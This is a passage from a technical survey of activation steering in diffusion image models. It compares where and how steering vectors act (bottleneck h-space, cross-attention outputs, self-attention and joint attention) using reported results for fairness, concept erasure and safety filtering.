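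The cancellation argument shows only that a symmetric shift is weak when it is small compared with the prediction; a larger one can work. Inserting $P_t$ into the formula for $x_{t-1}$ shows that the same small bracket multiplies the whole of $\epsilon_\theta$. The unmodified prediction also acts through that factor, a little at each of many steps, and it still turns noise into a picture. Classifier-free guidance shifts the prediction in both places too, and its effect is easy to see. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) supports this reading. It finds that scaling up the direction without Asyrp gives images very similar to those made with Asyrp, though it shows only examples and reports no measurements for this comparison.

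### What a shift in h-space does

Kwon and colleagues trained $\Delta h_t$ using CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. The training objective aligns the difference between the CLIP vectors of the edited and original estimates of the clean picture with the difference between those of two texts, such as "face" and "smiling face". A second term penalises changes to the picture. Because optimising a separate vector for every step took many iterations, in most experiments they instead trained a small network to compute $\Delta h_t$ from the current bottleneck activations and the step. Training this network takes about 20 minutes on three consumer graphics cards. The network is a map in the sense of the previous section, so the tests with fixed vectors are better evidence for steering vectors.

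In one test, a bottleneck vector optimised to make one face smile also made other faces smile. The average of the vectors from 20 images gave almost the same results as the vectors computed for each image. A shift optimised in the same way, but added to the noise prediction instead of the bottleneck, distorted the other images.

Kwon and colleagues report that the size of a change increases with the scale of the vector. Negative scales reversed the change, so a smile vector could also remove a smile, although training had never used that direction. Adding the vectors for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" together changed all three attributes at once. They also averaged the vectors over the editing steps and added that average at each step, with similar results. They still preferred a separate vector for each step, both for quality and because the results differed slightly on subjects outside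 the training data.

These claims of linearity and consistency rest on example images. Most of the paper's numbers come from other tests, including a survey in which 80 people compared Asyrp's edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model. They preferred Asyrp's edits in 95% of comparisons for ordinary changes to faces and in 63% for changes that took faces outside the training data, such as turning them into Pixar characters. The survey shows that the edits look good, but it does not measure how evenly an attribute grows with the scale.

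Kwon and colleagues edit only the early steps, until the estimated picture closely resembles the original. They leave the middle steps alone and add fresh noise near the end to sharpen details. The edits usually change the main object and seldom the overall style or surroundings. They also left open whether h-space would have the same meaning in Stable Diffusion, whose structure differs from their models.

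### The geometry of h-space

A fixed vector can work for every image and step only if directions in h-space keep their meaning. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, examined this through the map from the noisy image $x_t$ to the bottleneck. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of that map, the matrix that turns a small change $v$ of the noisy image into the resulting change $u = Jv$ of the bottleneck. They measure the length of $v$ by the size of its effect there:

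$$\|v\|^2_{\mathrm{pb}} = u^\top u = v^\top J^\top J\, v .$$

The changes with the largest effect are the leading right singular vectors of $J$, and the matching left singular vectors are directions in h-space. The calculation needs no labels, but someone has to look at the edited images to learn what each direction means. Park and colleagues then move the noisy image itself at a single step. This is not strictly activation steering, because they use the bottleneck only to find the direction.

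They found that the leading h-space directions stay similar across denoising steps in models trained on faces (CelebA-HQ) or flowers, but not in a model trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand kinds of object. Kwon and colleagues' evidence that one shift works at all steps came from faces, so it may depend partly on how uniform those pictures are. Directions for different images also become less similar as sampling proceeds, which suggests that a shared vector fits best in the early steps. In Stable Diffusion, similar prompts give similar directions, and the prompt influences them less towards the end of sampling.

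All this assumes that Euclidean distance is meaningful in h-space. Park and colleagues base this assumption on the linear behaviour that Kwon and colleagues reported. They also use the assumption to transfer a direction from one image to another with a single projection.

### One vector per concept in Stable Diffusion

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, brought the approach to a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. To learn the concept "female", they generate 1,000 images from a prompt $y^+$ such as "a photo of a woman". They add noise to these images and have the frozen U-Net predict the noise from a prompt $y^-$ that leaves the concept out, "a photo of a person". A vector $c$, added at the bottleneck, is the only thing that training can change:

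$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^+,\, t,\, y^-,\, c)\big\|^2 .$$

The images show women but the prompt does not mention them, so the loss falls only if $c$ supplies that information. The resulting vector has an entry for every position and channel of the bottleneck. During generation, the method adds the same vector at every step, $h' = h + c$, without the asymmetric process.

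To balance gender across images of a profession, such as doctor or secretary, the method picks the male or the female vector with equal probability for each image. Li and colleagues measure imbalance with a ratio that is 0 when CLIP classifies equal numbers of images as male and female, and 1 when it classifies them all as the same gender. Over 36 professions, the average ratio fell from 0.68 to 0.17. UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights, reached 0.22. When the prompts asked for a "successful" doctor or secretary, which tends to produce men, the vectors reached 0.23 and UCE only 0.52. Because the balance comes from the random choice, the low ratios are evidence that the vectors usually produce the intended gender, even for professions that never appeared in training.

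For safety, Li and colleagues learned a vector for the opposite of the unwanted concept. They generated training images with "sexual" as a negative prompt, which steers the sampler away from a word, and then left out the negative prompt while fitting the vector. Learning a vector for "sexual" and subtracting it worked less well. Their final model adds an anti-sexual and an anti-violence vector. On I2P, the share of images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged fell from 41% to 27%.

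| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with | Flagged on I2P | Sexual prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| no safety method | 41% | 38% |
| bottleneck vectors | 27% | 22% |
| SLD (guidance away from unsafe concepts) | 20% | 15% |
| SLD and bottleneck vectors | 16% | 9% |

The vectors alone are thus weaker than SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion), which changes the final prediction, but they remove some images that SLD misses. Side effects were modest, with FID rising from 14.09 to 15.98 and the CLIP score falling from 31.33 to 31.03 on 30,000 ordinary captions. Vectors for broad categories such as hate improved safety further but damaged the images more, so Li and colleagues left them out.

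Researchers have continued to use the bottleneck. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) combines the bottleneck activations of two images to put the content of one into the other. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space to transfer an artist's style, a kind of change Asyrp seldom made. It reports that activations from different artists form separate clusters even at high noise. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on Asyrp's three phases.

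### The exact dependence on architecture

Kwon and colleagues chose the bottleneck because it has the smallest grid and, they argue, the most abstract content. A diffusion transformer of constant width, such as DiT or FLUX.1, has no bottleneck and therefore no h-space, so it has no corresponding layer where a vector learned for the bottleneck can be applied. This dependence on architecture does not come from text conditioning, since h-space was first identified in models without any text.

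*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* directly tests the further claim that a model without a bottleneck cannot be steered at comparable layers. Its two-part method, NA-RFM, uses labelled example images to make a model draw a chosen class.

The first, noise alignment, works at high noise, where only coarse features of the picture can be made out. It approximates the images of class $c$ by their mean $\mu_c$ and their main directions of variation, the columns of $V_c$, with variances $\nu_{cj}$. Write $\rho_t = \sigma_t/\alpha_t$ for the ratio of noise to signal and $\tilde x_t = x_t/\alpha_t$ for the rescaled noisy image. The estimate of the clean image is then

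$$D_c(\tilde x_t) = \mu_c + V_c\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\nu_{cj}}{\nu_{cj}+\rho_t^2}\right)V_c^\top(\tilde x_t-\mu_c).$$

The estimate shrinks towards the mean in directions where the class varies little compared with the noise. The method computes a second estimate in the same way from all images and adds a multiple of the difference between the two estimates to the network's own estimate of the clean image. Noise alignment therefore changes the network's output and is not activation steering.

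The second part is activation steering, with a direction from a recursive feature machine (RFM). The method adds a little noise to the labelled images, runs them through the network and records the activations of one block. A kernel regression then learns to separate the target class from the rest by comparing activations with one another. At first all directions in activation space count equally in these comparisons. The RFM computes the gradient of the regression at every example, gives more weight to directions along which the prediction changes most, and fits the regression again. After several rounds, the leading directions, with their signs set to favour the target class, combine into a vector $v_c$ of length one. During sampling, the block's activation $H$ becomes

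$$H' = H + w\,\|H\|\,v_c .$$

The method runs the network with and without this change, then extrapolates from the unsteered estimate of the clean image towards the steered one, by a factor of up to 12 in the ImageNet runs. The overall steering is therefore stronger than the strength $w$ alone suggests.

### Results on U-Nets

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, an independent classifier assigned 96.6% of the images steered with NA-RFM to the intended class. TFG, a method that follows the gradients of a classifier at every step, reached 77.1%. NA-RFM also had the better FID, 41.4 against 73.9. Most of the accuracy came from steering the activations, which reached 94.8% without noise alignment. Noise alignment without steering reached at most 80%, with an FID of 120.

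The gains are less clear elsewhere. On four ImageNet classes, NA-RFM's average accuracy was 75.8%, against 59.8% for TFG. NA-RFM also did better on combinations of facial attributes, such as old and male, but its images scored worse than TFG's on the quality measure. On four bird species, three of them absent from the model's training classes, its accuracy was only 14.1%, against 2.2% for TFG.

Steering at the bottleneck gave only 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.9% at the last encoder block before it and 95.4% at a decoder block. The bottleneck has a 4 by 4 grid, while the other two blocks have 8 by 8 grids. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* offers two explanations: the smaller grid leaves less room for spatial detail, and skip connections carry unsteered activations around the bottleneck, whereas a change in the encoder passes through both the bottleneck and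 the skip connections. The result may not hold for every task, since the experiments on faces did use the bottleneck, but it weakens the idea that models without a bottleneck lack the best place to steer.

The schedule also differs from Asyrp's. Steering only in the second half of the steps reached 90.2%, compared with 24.2% for steering only in the first half. The direction is a poor match for early steps because it comes from images with little noise, whose activations align poorly with those of very noisy images.

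NA-RFM also works alongside a prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it learned a direction from about 600 photographs with a blurred background and 600 with a sharp one. Steering with this direction reduced background sharpness by 27.6% over 100 images and raised the ratio of foreground to background sharpness from 2.25 to 2.58. The steering was applied to a convolutional block in the encoder, outside both the bottleneck and the cross-attention layers.

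### The same method on a transformer

SiT-XL/2 is a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks. NA-RFM ran it without a class label and added the learned direction at two or three middle blocks. The table gives accuracy and FID for 256 images per class, next to the ImageNet U-Net's results.

| Class | SiT, noise alignment only | SiT, with activation steering | SiT blocks steered | U-Net, NA-RFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
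| nematode (a worm) | 46.9%, FID 197.0 | 52.7%, FID 202.4 | 16, 20 | 83.2%, FID 138.5 |
| kuvasz (a dog breed) | 2.7%, FID 197.3 | 28.5%, FID 172.3 | 12, 16, 20 | 30.5%, FID 138.4 |
| hamster | 1.6%, FID 227.7 | 81.6%, FID 129.1 | 16, 18, 20 | 91.8%, FID 56.3 |
| tandem bicycle | 0.4%, FID 261.8 | 82.4%, FID 103.5 | 16, 20 | 97.7%, FID 53.9 |
| Average | 12.9%, FID 220.9 | 61.3%, FID 151.8 | | 75.8%, FID 98 |

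Steering clearly worked for hamsters and tandem bicycles. Almost none of the images showed the class before steering, and more than 80% did afterwards. A transformer without a bottleneck can therefore respond strongly to a direction added in its middle blocks. For nematodes, the gain was only six percentage points, and the FID was slightly worse.

Image quality remains poor for SiT, with an average FID of 151.8. Small image sets raise FID, but the U-Net averages 98 with the same set size of 256 images. Without an FID for unsteered SiT images, it is hard to tell how much of the poor quality comes from steering. Every SiT run also used noise alignment, so the table has no accuracy for steering alone. On the U-Net, steering alone produced the 97.7% accuracy for tandem bicycles.

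The choice of blocks is the weakest part of the SiT test. The blocks, strength, extrapolation factor and range of steps all differ from class to class, and the paper leaves a systematic search to future work. On the ImageNet U-Net, by contrast, one block served all four classes. The SiT figures show what steering can achieve with settings fitted to each class, but they give little guidance on which blocks to steer for a new class or in another transformer.

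Neither network in this comparison takes text, so the test separates the effect of the backbone from that of the text route better than any experiment on FLUX.1 could. However, SiT learned from labelled images of these same four classes, which may have given it directions that the U-Net, trained without labels, did not form. SiT also works on compressed latents, while the U-Net works on pixels. The gap between 61.3% and 75.8% therefore does not measure the backbone's contribution alone.

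## Whether other layers can be steered, and whether the U-Net matters

The claim that steering depends on architecture can mean that steering needs a U-Net or that it needs separate cross-attention layers. Tests on SANA and PixArt-α can distinguish these two claims because both models are transformers with cross-attention layers but no U-Net.

Konovalova and colleagues conflated the two claims in the first version of their paper (April 2026), where they described the cross-attention that CASteer relies on as a usual feature of U-Nets. In a later version, they write that CASteer acts on cross-attention (CA) outputs "used in U-Net or a CA-based DiT", but the same subsection still cites CASteer among methods that operate on U-Nets.

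### CASteer on a transformer

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, tested their method on SANA as well as on two U-Nets, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. CASteer averages differences over contrastive prompt pairs to get a steering vector $s$ of length one for each cross-attention layer. It then changes the layer's output $c$ at every image token to

$$c' = c - \beta\,(s^\top c)\,s .$$

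With $\beta=1$ this projects out the component along $s$, and with the default $\beta=2$ it reverses that component. An optional clipping rule leaves a token unchanged if its component is negative, since the concept is then presumably absent. The vectors for SANA came from a single denoising step of its distilled version, SANA-Sprint.

| SANA | Unsteered | CASteer without clipping | CASteer with clipping |
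|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet detections on I2P | 91 | 9 | 2 |
| Images on I2P that Q16 flags | 46.1% | 40.1% | 30.5% |
| CLIP score for Snoopy, Snoopy erased | 79.7 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| CLIP score for Mickey Mouse, Snoopy erased | 76.1 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Van Gogh prompts whose images GPT-4o recognises as his style, style erased | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| CLIP score on ordinary captions, nudity erased | 29.28 | 28.79 | 29.01 |
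| FID on ordinary captions, nudity erased | 22.65 | 22.89 | 23.51 |

The CLIP scores for characters are on a larger scale than those for captions, so the two should not be compared.

CASteer clearly does not need a U-Net, since it also works on SANA, which has none. The nudity result on SANA is less impressive than it looks, because the unsteered model produces only 91 detections, compared with 282 for SDXL, and 65 of the 91 are bellies or armpits. The Q16 result does not have this problem, and steering with clipping reduced the share of flagged images by 15.6 percentage points on SANA and 15.4 on SDXL. Clipping mattered much more on SANA, where steering without it hardly changed the share of flagged images for prompts about hate or harassment. On SDXL, the results with and without clipping differed by less than a percentage point overall.

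The side effects also differ between models. Erasing Snoopy left Mickey Mouse recognisable on SANA but changed the rest of the picture more than on SDXL. Mickey's CLIP score fell by 1.1 points on SANA and 4.9 on SDXL, while the FID between steered and unsteered pictures of him was 96.5 on SANA and 70.7 on SDXL.

Gaintseva and colleagues also varied the steering strength $\beta$. With clipping, NudeNet detections on SANA fell from 17 at $\beta=1$ to 2 at $\beta=2$ and stayed at 2 up to $\beta=4$. Without clipping, they fell from 20 to 9 and then rose to 21 at $\beta=4$. They may have risen because the formula turns a component $a$ into $(1-\beta)a$. At $\beta=4$, a token with a component of −1, which had no nudity to remove, ends up with +3.

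Image quality barely changed over this range on SANA or SDXL, but on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without clipping, the FID rose from 14.04 to 51.05. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4 are both U-Nets, so the type of backbone does not determine how well a model tolerates strong steering. The difference may come partly from the vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 used a separate vector for each denoising step, while SDXL and SANA used one vector per layer from a distilled model.

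Steering cross-attention outputs also works on PixArt-α and its successor PixArt-Σ. Researchers added vectors computed from 35 prompt pairs, and the concept grew stronger with the steering strength in their example images. A vector for surprise, computed only from prompts about people, also gave a cat a surprised expression. Subtracting a vector to suppress a concept was less reliable, probably because the prompt kept supplying the concept. Subtraction can also be weak on a U-Net. When Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted a constant amount of the Snoopy vector on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score fell only from 78.5 to 72.7, whereas the rule above lowered it to 45.8. The rule for changing the activations seems to matter more here than the backbone.

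### Steering outside the cross-attention output

Gaintseva and colleagues chose the cross-attention outputs because, they argue, cross-attention is the only place where the prompt enters the network. However, SDXL, one of the models they tested, also receives prompt information through a pooled text embedding. They acknowledge that they did not evaluate models without cross-attention, which may need a different method.

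In models that have cross-attention, steering anything outside the cross-attention layers, such as the outputs of self-attention or the feed-forward network, produced images "completely out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything the model normally draws. The paper gives no measurements for this and does not list the strengths tried.

The paper does give scores for sites inside the cross-attention layer. The text names Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the model, but the scores match those of SDXL.

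| Site steered | CLIP score for Snoopy |
|---|---|
| none | 74.3 |
| keys and values | 62.8 |
| outputs of individual heads | 48.9 |
| output of the whole layer | 48.7 |

The last two rows agree, which is unsurprising because only the output matrix lies between the heads and the layer's output. Steering keys and values erased less of Snoopy but also changed pictures of Mickey Mouse less, with an FID of 43.5 against 68.5.

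The failure outside cross-attention may come from CASteer's rule, which treats a component of zero along $s$ as the absence of the concept. That is reasonable for cross-attention outputs, where SDXL heatmaps show a low component all over pictures of Pikachu or a dog and a high one on the tokens that form Snoopy. Elsewhere in the network, tokens may have a large component along $s$ whatever the picture shows. Suppose it is 10 without Snoopy and 12 with him. Erasing Snoopy requires moving 12 to 10, but with $\beta=2$ the rule moves 12 to −12 and, on unrelated pictures, 10 to −10, which could easily ruin an image. Nobody has tested this explanation on SANA or SDXL, but it would account for a total failure at sites where other methods succeed.

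Other methods do succeed there. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* added a vector to steer a convolutional block in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and whole transformer blocks in SiT. *D-Scope* (2026) describes steering in SANA, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt at the state after the fifteenth block. Its directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The paper's benchmark has 1,000 cases. Half use prompts that leave the concept open, and half use prompts that contradict it, such as a request for a closed rosebud when the target is a different stage of bloom. *D-Scope* also defines a reference scale for each step, the typical length of the state in 200 unmodified generations. A steering strength set relative to this length transfers more easily between sites and steps than a fixed number does.

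### Steering only some cross-attention layers

CASteer normally steers every cross-attention layer. To test how many layers are needed, Gaintseva and colleagues took a prompt for a portrait of an angry man and tried to remove the anger in SDXL by steering only the first $k$ layers, only the last $k$, or a single layer. Steering any single layer had almost no visible effect. Steering most of them removed the anger but could also alter the layout or turn the man into someone else. Steering only the last few was a good compromise between removing the anger and preserving the rest of the image.

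The weak effect of steering a single layer is understandable, because SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers that all receive the same prompt, and the others can supply what one leaves out. The results for the angry man are example images, but a follow-up test measured the effect of steering only the last 36 layers. Van Gogh's style disappeared as completely as it did with all layers, and pictures in other artists' styles changed less, with an LPIPS of 0.12 instead of 0.19. Snoopy's CLIP score fell only to 57.2, compared with 48.7 for all layers. In SDXL, then, steering the late layers is enough to remove a style but not a character.

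### The argument for cross-attention outputs over prompt embeddings

Gaintseva and colleagues also argue mathematically, from four premises, that steering cross-attention outputs can achieve at least as much as steering the text embedding, the output of the text encoder.

1. All the cross-attention outputs together form one long vector $h \in \mathbb{R}^m$, and a continuous function $\mathcal{L}(h)$ measures how much of the unwanted concept appears in the picture.
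2. Near a given prompt, $h$ depends approximately linearly on the text embedding $e \in \mathbb{R}^n$, so $h \approx h_0 + G(e-e_0)$ for some matrix $G$.
3. Both kinds of steering have the same budget: they may change $h$ by a vector of length at most $\rho$.
4. Changing the embedding by $\delta e$ changes $h$ by $G\,\delta e$, so embedding steering can reach only changes of this form. Steering $h$ directly can reach any change $\Delta h$ within the budget.

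Every change available to embedding steering is therefore also available to direct steering, and the best result over a larger set cannot be worse:

$$\inf_{\|\Delta h\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(h_0+\Delta h)\;\le\;\inf_{\|G\,\delta e\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(h_0+G\,\delta e).$$

The two sets are equal only if $G$ has rank $m$. This is impossible in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the text embedding has only $77 \times 768 = 59{,}136$ entries, while one cross-attention layer at full resolution outputs $4{,}096 \times 320 = 1{,}310{,}720$ values. Direct steering can therefore reach many more changes, such as one that affects a single region of the picture. It does strictly better only if one of these extra changes removes more of the concept than any embedding change can.

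The argument is valid but has limited practical relevance, because it compares the best possible interventions at each site. CASteer uses one averaged direction per layer without searching for the best intervention, so it is not guaranteed to beat a well-chosen change to the embedding. The first premise also fails for SDXL if the intervention changes the pooled text embedding, which affects the image without passing through cross-attention.

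The reasoning also applies to layers other than cross-attention. A layer adds its output to the state, so changing the output by $\Delta$ has the same effect as changing the state right after the layer by $\Delta$. Steering the state can therefore achieve at least as much as steering the cross-attention output. If Gaintseva and colleagues failed outside cross-attention, the difficulty lies in finding the right direction and amount, not in those sites allowing too little control.

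### Details the prompt leaves open

CASteer removes things that a prompt names or implies, such as Mickey Mouse from "a mouse from Disneyland". *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* deals with details the prompt doesn't specify, such as gender in "a photo of a person". As described earlier, it steers by adding a direction from a logistic regression. The same regressions also serve as probes, which test what can be read from a layer's activations.

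The researchers generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from open prompts and labeled each one with a separate classifier, for example as male or female. They averaged the activations over all image positions after each attention layer at each step, and trained a probe to predict the label from the average. Probes on self-attention were generally more accurate than probes on cross-attention, and both kinds were most accurate around the middle of the U-Net.

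The cross-attention formula makes this plausible. The prompt "A photo of a person" supplies no text value for "woman", so gender can show up in a layer's output only through the attention weights. The researchers conclude that the starting noise contains scattered cues, such as a hairstyle in one part of the picture and lipstick in another, and that self-attention makes these cues consistent.

They then tested whether steering follows the same pattern. They applied a randomly chosen direction to each batch of images, aiming for equal shares across genders, across three age groups and across four racial groups. They measured the results with Fairness Discrepancy, the Euclidean distance between the actual and target shares. For one prompt and two genders, a value of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 to about 56 to 44.

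| Steering in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| after self-attention in the same blocks | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| after self-attention, main experiment | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| bottleneck vectors of Li and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |

Steering after self-attention was better for all three attributes. CLIP similarity to the unsteered images was slightly lower, and image quality was about the same except for race, where the FID was 129.5 against 120.3.

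The comparison provides limited evidence about layer types. Within a block, self-attention and cross-attention add their outputs to the same state, one directly after the other, so a vector added after self-attention enters the state just one layer earlier than a vector added after cross-attention. Much of the gap probably comes from the directions, which the probes estimated better from self-attention activations, and less from where the vector is added.

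In figures that the paper takes from an earlier comparison, the bottleneck vectors of Li and colleagues did better than self-attention steering on age and race, but the resulting images were less similar to the originals. Every direction in the main experiment also used the self-attention layer in the U-Net's middle block, usually with layers close to it. Any advantage in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 results could therefore come from using self-attention, from steering near the middle of the U-Net, or both.

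When the selected layers were fine-tuned instead of steered, one layer type did better for gender and the other for age and race. It is unclear which was which, because the figures labelled cross-attention are identical to the paper's main fine-tuning results. According to the supplement, those results used self-attention layers for gender and age.

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* also claims that the model uses one mechanism to choose details the prompt leaves open and another to follow explicit instructions. Its evidence is that probes could distinguish the activations behind images from a general prompt from those behind images from a specific one, such as "a photo of a man". Accuracy ranged from 57% for "a sad person" to 89% for "a younger person", where guessing gives 50%. But the two prompts contain different words, so the activations should differ somewhat even if the mechanism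 is the same. Directions learned from specific prompts also balanced gender about as well as those learned from general prompts (discrepancies of 0.087 and 0.089), though they changed the images more.

Cross-attention can also determine gender when the prompt specifies it. In one SANA example, the researchers gave a single cross-attention layer the prompt "a photo of a woman" and all other layers a prompt about a doctor writing notes, which changed the doctor from a man to a woman. Replacing a layer's whole prompt at every step is a much larger intervention than the single-layer steering that had no visible effect in SDXL.

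### Self-attention steering in larger models

In SDXL, the researchers steered 100 images towards Obama, using the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which typically gives Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They used probes to select 20 of the 70 self-attention layers. Similarity is the cosine between the CLIP vectors of the steered and unsteered images.

| Self-attention layers steered | Success | Similarity to the unsteered image |
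|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| all 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering only the layers chosen using their probes preserved much more of the original picture than steering all layers, but succeeded slightly less often. The paper does not report the share of images that showed Obama before steering, so the effect of steering random layers is unclear.

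On SANA, the researchers steered gender at 6 of the 20 self-attention layers. Example images show the intended change, and the background changes less than when they steered all 20. Self-attention steering therefore works on a transformer, but there are no measurements comparing it with steering the cross-attention outputs.

In FLUX, which has neither a U-Net nor cross-attention layers, the researchers added the vectors to the image part of the block outputs, at 10 blocks chosen with the probes. Steering towards "woman" raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering towards "man" raised the share of men from 39% to 95%. Similarity to the unsteered images was 0.869 and 0.831, respectively. This contradicts the general claim that steering requires cross-attention layers. However, the test covered only one attribute, which the prompt left open, so it does not show that steering at the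 same site would erase something the prompt requests.

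## Where to intervene when text and image share one attention operation

CASteer erases a concept from the prompt's contribution to each image token. In joint attention, no layer outputs that contribution alone, so applying the same rule there can also remove content from the rest of the image.

### The text part and the image part of an attention output

Take one attention head and one image token with query $q$. Let $a_j = \exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt d)$ be the weight of token $j$ before normalisation, and add up these weights separately for text and image tokens:

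$$S_{\mathrm{txt}}=\sum_{j\in\mathrm{text}}a_j,\qquad S_{\mathrm{img}}=\sum_{j\in\mathrm{image}}a_j,\qquad m=\frac{S_{\mathrm{txt}}}{S_{\mathrm{txt}}+S_{\mathrm{img}}}.$$

The head's output for this token is then

$$o = m\,\bar o^{\,\mathrm{txt}}+(1-m)\,\bar o^{\,\mathrm{img}},\qquad \bar o^{\,\mathrm{txt}}=\frac{1}{S_{\mathrm{txt}}}\sum_{j\in\mathrm{text}}a_jv_j,$$

with $\bar o^{\,\mathrm{img}}$ defined in the same way over the image tokens. Given the same queries, keys and values, $\bar o^{\,\mathrm{txt}}$ is exactly what a cross-attention head would return, and $\bar o^{\,\mathrm{img}}$ is what a self-attention head would return. A cross-attention transformer adds the two to the state in separate layers.

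Suppose the text tokens "dog" and "grass" have unnormalised weights of 3 and 1 and values of (4, 0) and (0, 4). Two image tokens have weights of 4 and 8 and values of (0, 3) and (3, 0).

| | Text part | Image part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | two outputs |
| Joint attention, $m=0.25$ | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.5, 0.75) | (2.25, 1) |

Suppose the steering vector for "dog" is (1, 0). When cross-attention and self-attention are separate layers, projecting out this vector changes the cross-attention output from (3, 1) to (0, 1) and leaves the self-attention output alone. In joint attention, the same projection changes the output from (2.25, 1) to (0, 1), and 1.5 of the 2.25 it removes came from other image tokens. That part may represent a dog already forming in the image, or something unrelated that lies along the same direction.

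The text share $m$ also varies for reasons unrelated to the prompt. If the weight of the second image token rises from 8 to 24, $m$ falls to 0.125 and the text part halves, although $\bar o^{\,\mathrm{txt}}$ is still (3, 1). The ratio of a fixed steering strength to the prompt's contribution therefore varies too.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports this share for Qwen-Image. Averaged over heads, blocks and denoising steps, image tokens gave about 24% of their attention to text on the 553 short prompts of GenEval, and almost the same on 1,000 longer Chinese prompts. The image part therefore usually has about three times the weight of the text part.

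The text contribution still exists, and a modified model could calculate it separately. Summed over heads $h$ with their parts $W_O^h$ of the output matrix, it is $t=\sum_h m^h\,\bar o^{\,\mathrm{txt},h}\,W_O^h$. Applying CASteer's rule to this term alone would change the layer's output $y$ to

$$y' = y-\beta\,(s^\top t)\,s .$$

Existing methods for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 intervene at different points. Meral and colleagues add vectors to the block outputs, Konovalova and colleagues change text states, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* changes the updates to image tokens, and Yang and colleagues rotate queries and keys. None of them steers $t$ alone. Even steering $t$ alone would not isolate the prompt's contribution, because after the first block the text states also contain information from the image.

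### The candidate sites

| Site | What a change there reaches | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| text-stream state after a block | the keys and values that all image tokens use in later blocks | select a region directly, or undo what the image has already absorbed |
| image-stream state after a block | all later computation on the chosen tokens, including a single region | separate the prompt's contribution from the rest of the picture |
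| attention output, text rows | the text state, and through it the image from the next block on | affect the image within the same block |
| attention output, image rows | the image state within the same block | separate the text part from the image part |
| output of a single head | whatever that head contributes | control a concept that many other heads also supply |
| rotation of queries and keys | how much the tokens attend to one another | change the values, so it cannot add new content in that layer |
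| pooled text embedding | the scales, shifts and gates of every block | carry fine detail, or change the text tokens at their source |
| modulation of one block | every token of a stream in that block | apply a different function to different tokens |

The attention outputs are easiest to access in double-stream blocks, where the text and image streams have separate updates. FLUX.1's single-stream blocks run attention and the feed-forward network in parallel and combine their results, so the block's output mixes the two. Text and image tokens can still be separated there because they keep their places in the sequence. *ToMA* (2025), a method for speeding up generation by merging similar tokens, splits the sequence into its text and image parts, merges tokens within each part, and rejoins the parts.

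Changing the pooled text embedding has broad effects but offers little precision. Because FLUX.1 adds this embedding to the vector for the noise level, a large change could also act like a change in the noise level. The localisation studies described below examine the two streams and the attention heads, but do not measure how much of a concept is carried by modulation.

### What the text stream holds at different depths

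Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, use the size of the text part to find the blocks that draw a given subject. For image token $i$ and text token $j$, they calculate

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\|\sum_h A^h_{ij}\,v^h_j\,W^h_O\Big\| ,$$

where $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$. They average this over image tokens, prompts and seeds, and select the $K$ blocks where the words that name the subject contribute most. Their printed formula normalises the weights over text tokens only, with a footnote that MM-DiT uses shared attention. Under shared attention each weight also contains the factor $m$, so a block whose image tokens attend mostly to one another would score lower.

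To check the selection, Zarei and colleagues run the model on a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" and again on a neutral version, "a character walking through a desert". In the selected blocks of the first run, they replace the text input with the text input from the neutral run. The test set covers 1,108 artists' styles and 171 other subjects, including celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content.

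In FLUX, the replacement removed characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals, whose representation seems to extend over more blocks. SANA's knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks, while PixArt-α's was spread more widely. In PixArt-α, replacing the text in 4 of the 28 blocks removed the style of about 80% of the artists, but removing Van Gogh's took about 12 blocks.

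The size of a block's text contribution is a useful but imperfect guide to where to intervene. On PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues compared the six blocks with the largest text contributions with the best window of six adjacent blocks, which they found by searching all such windows. The best window lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, while the blocks with the largest text contributions lowered it to 0.778. The search took about 28 times as long as selecting blocks by text contribution.

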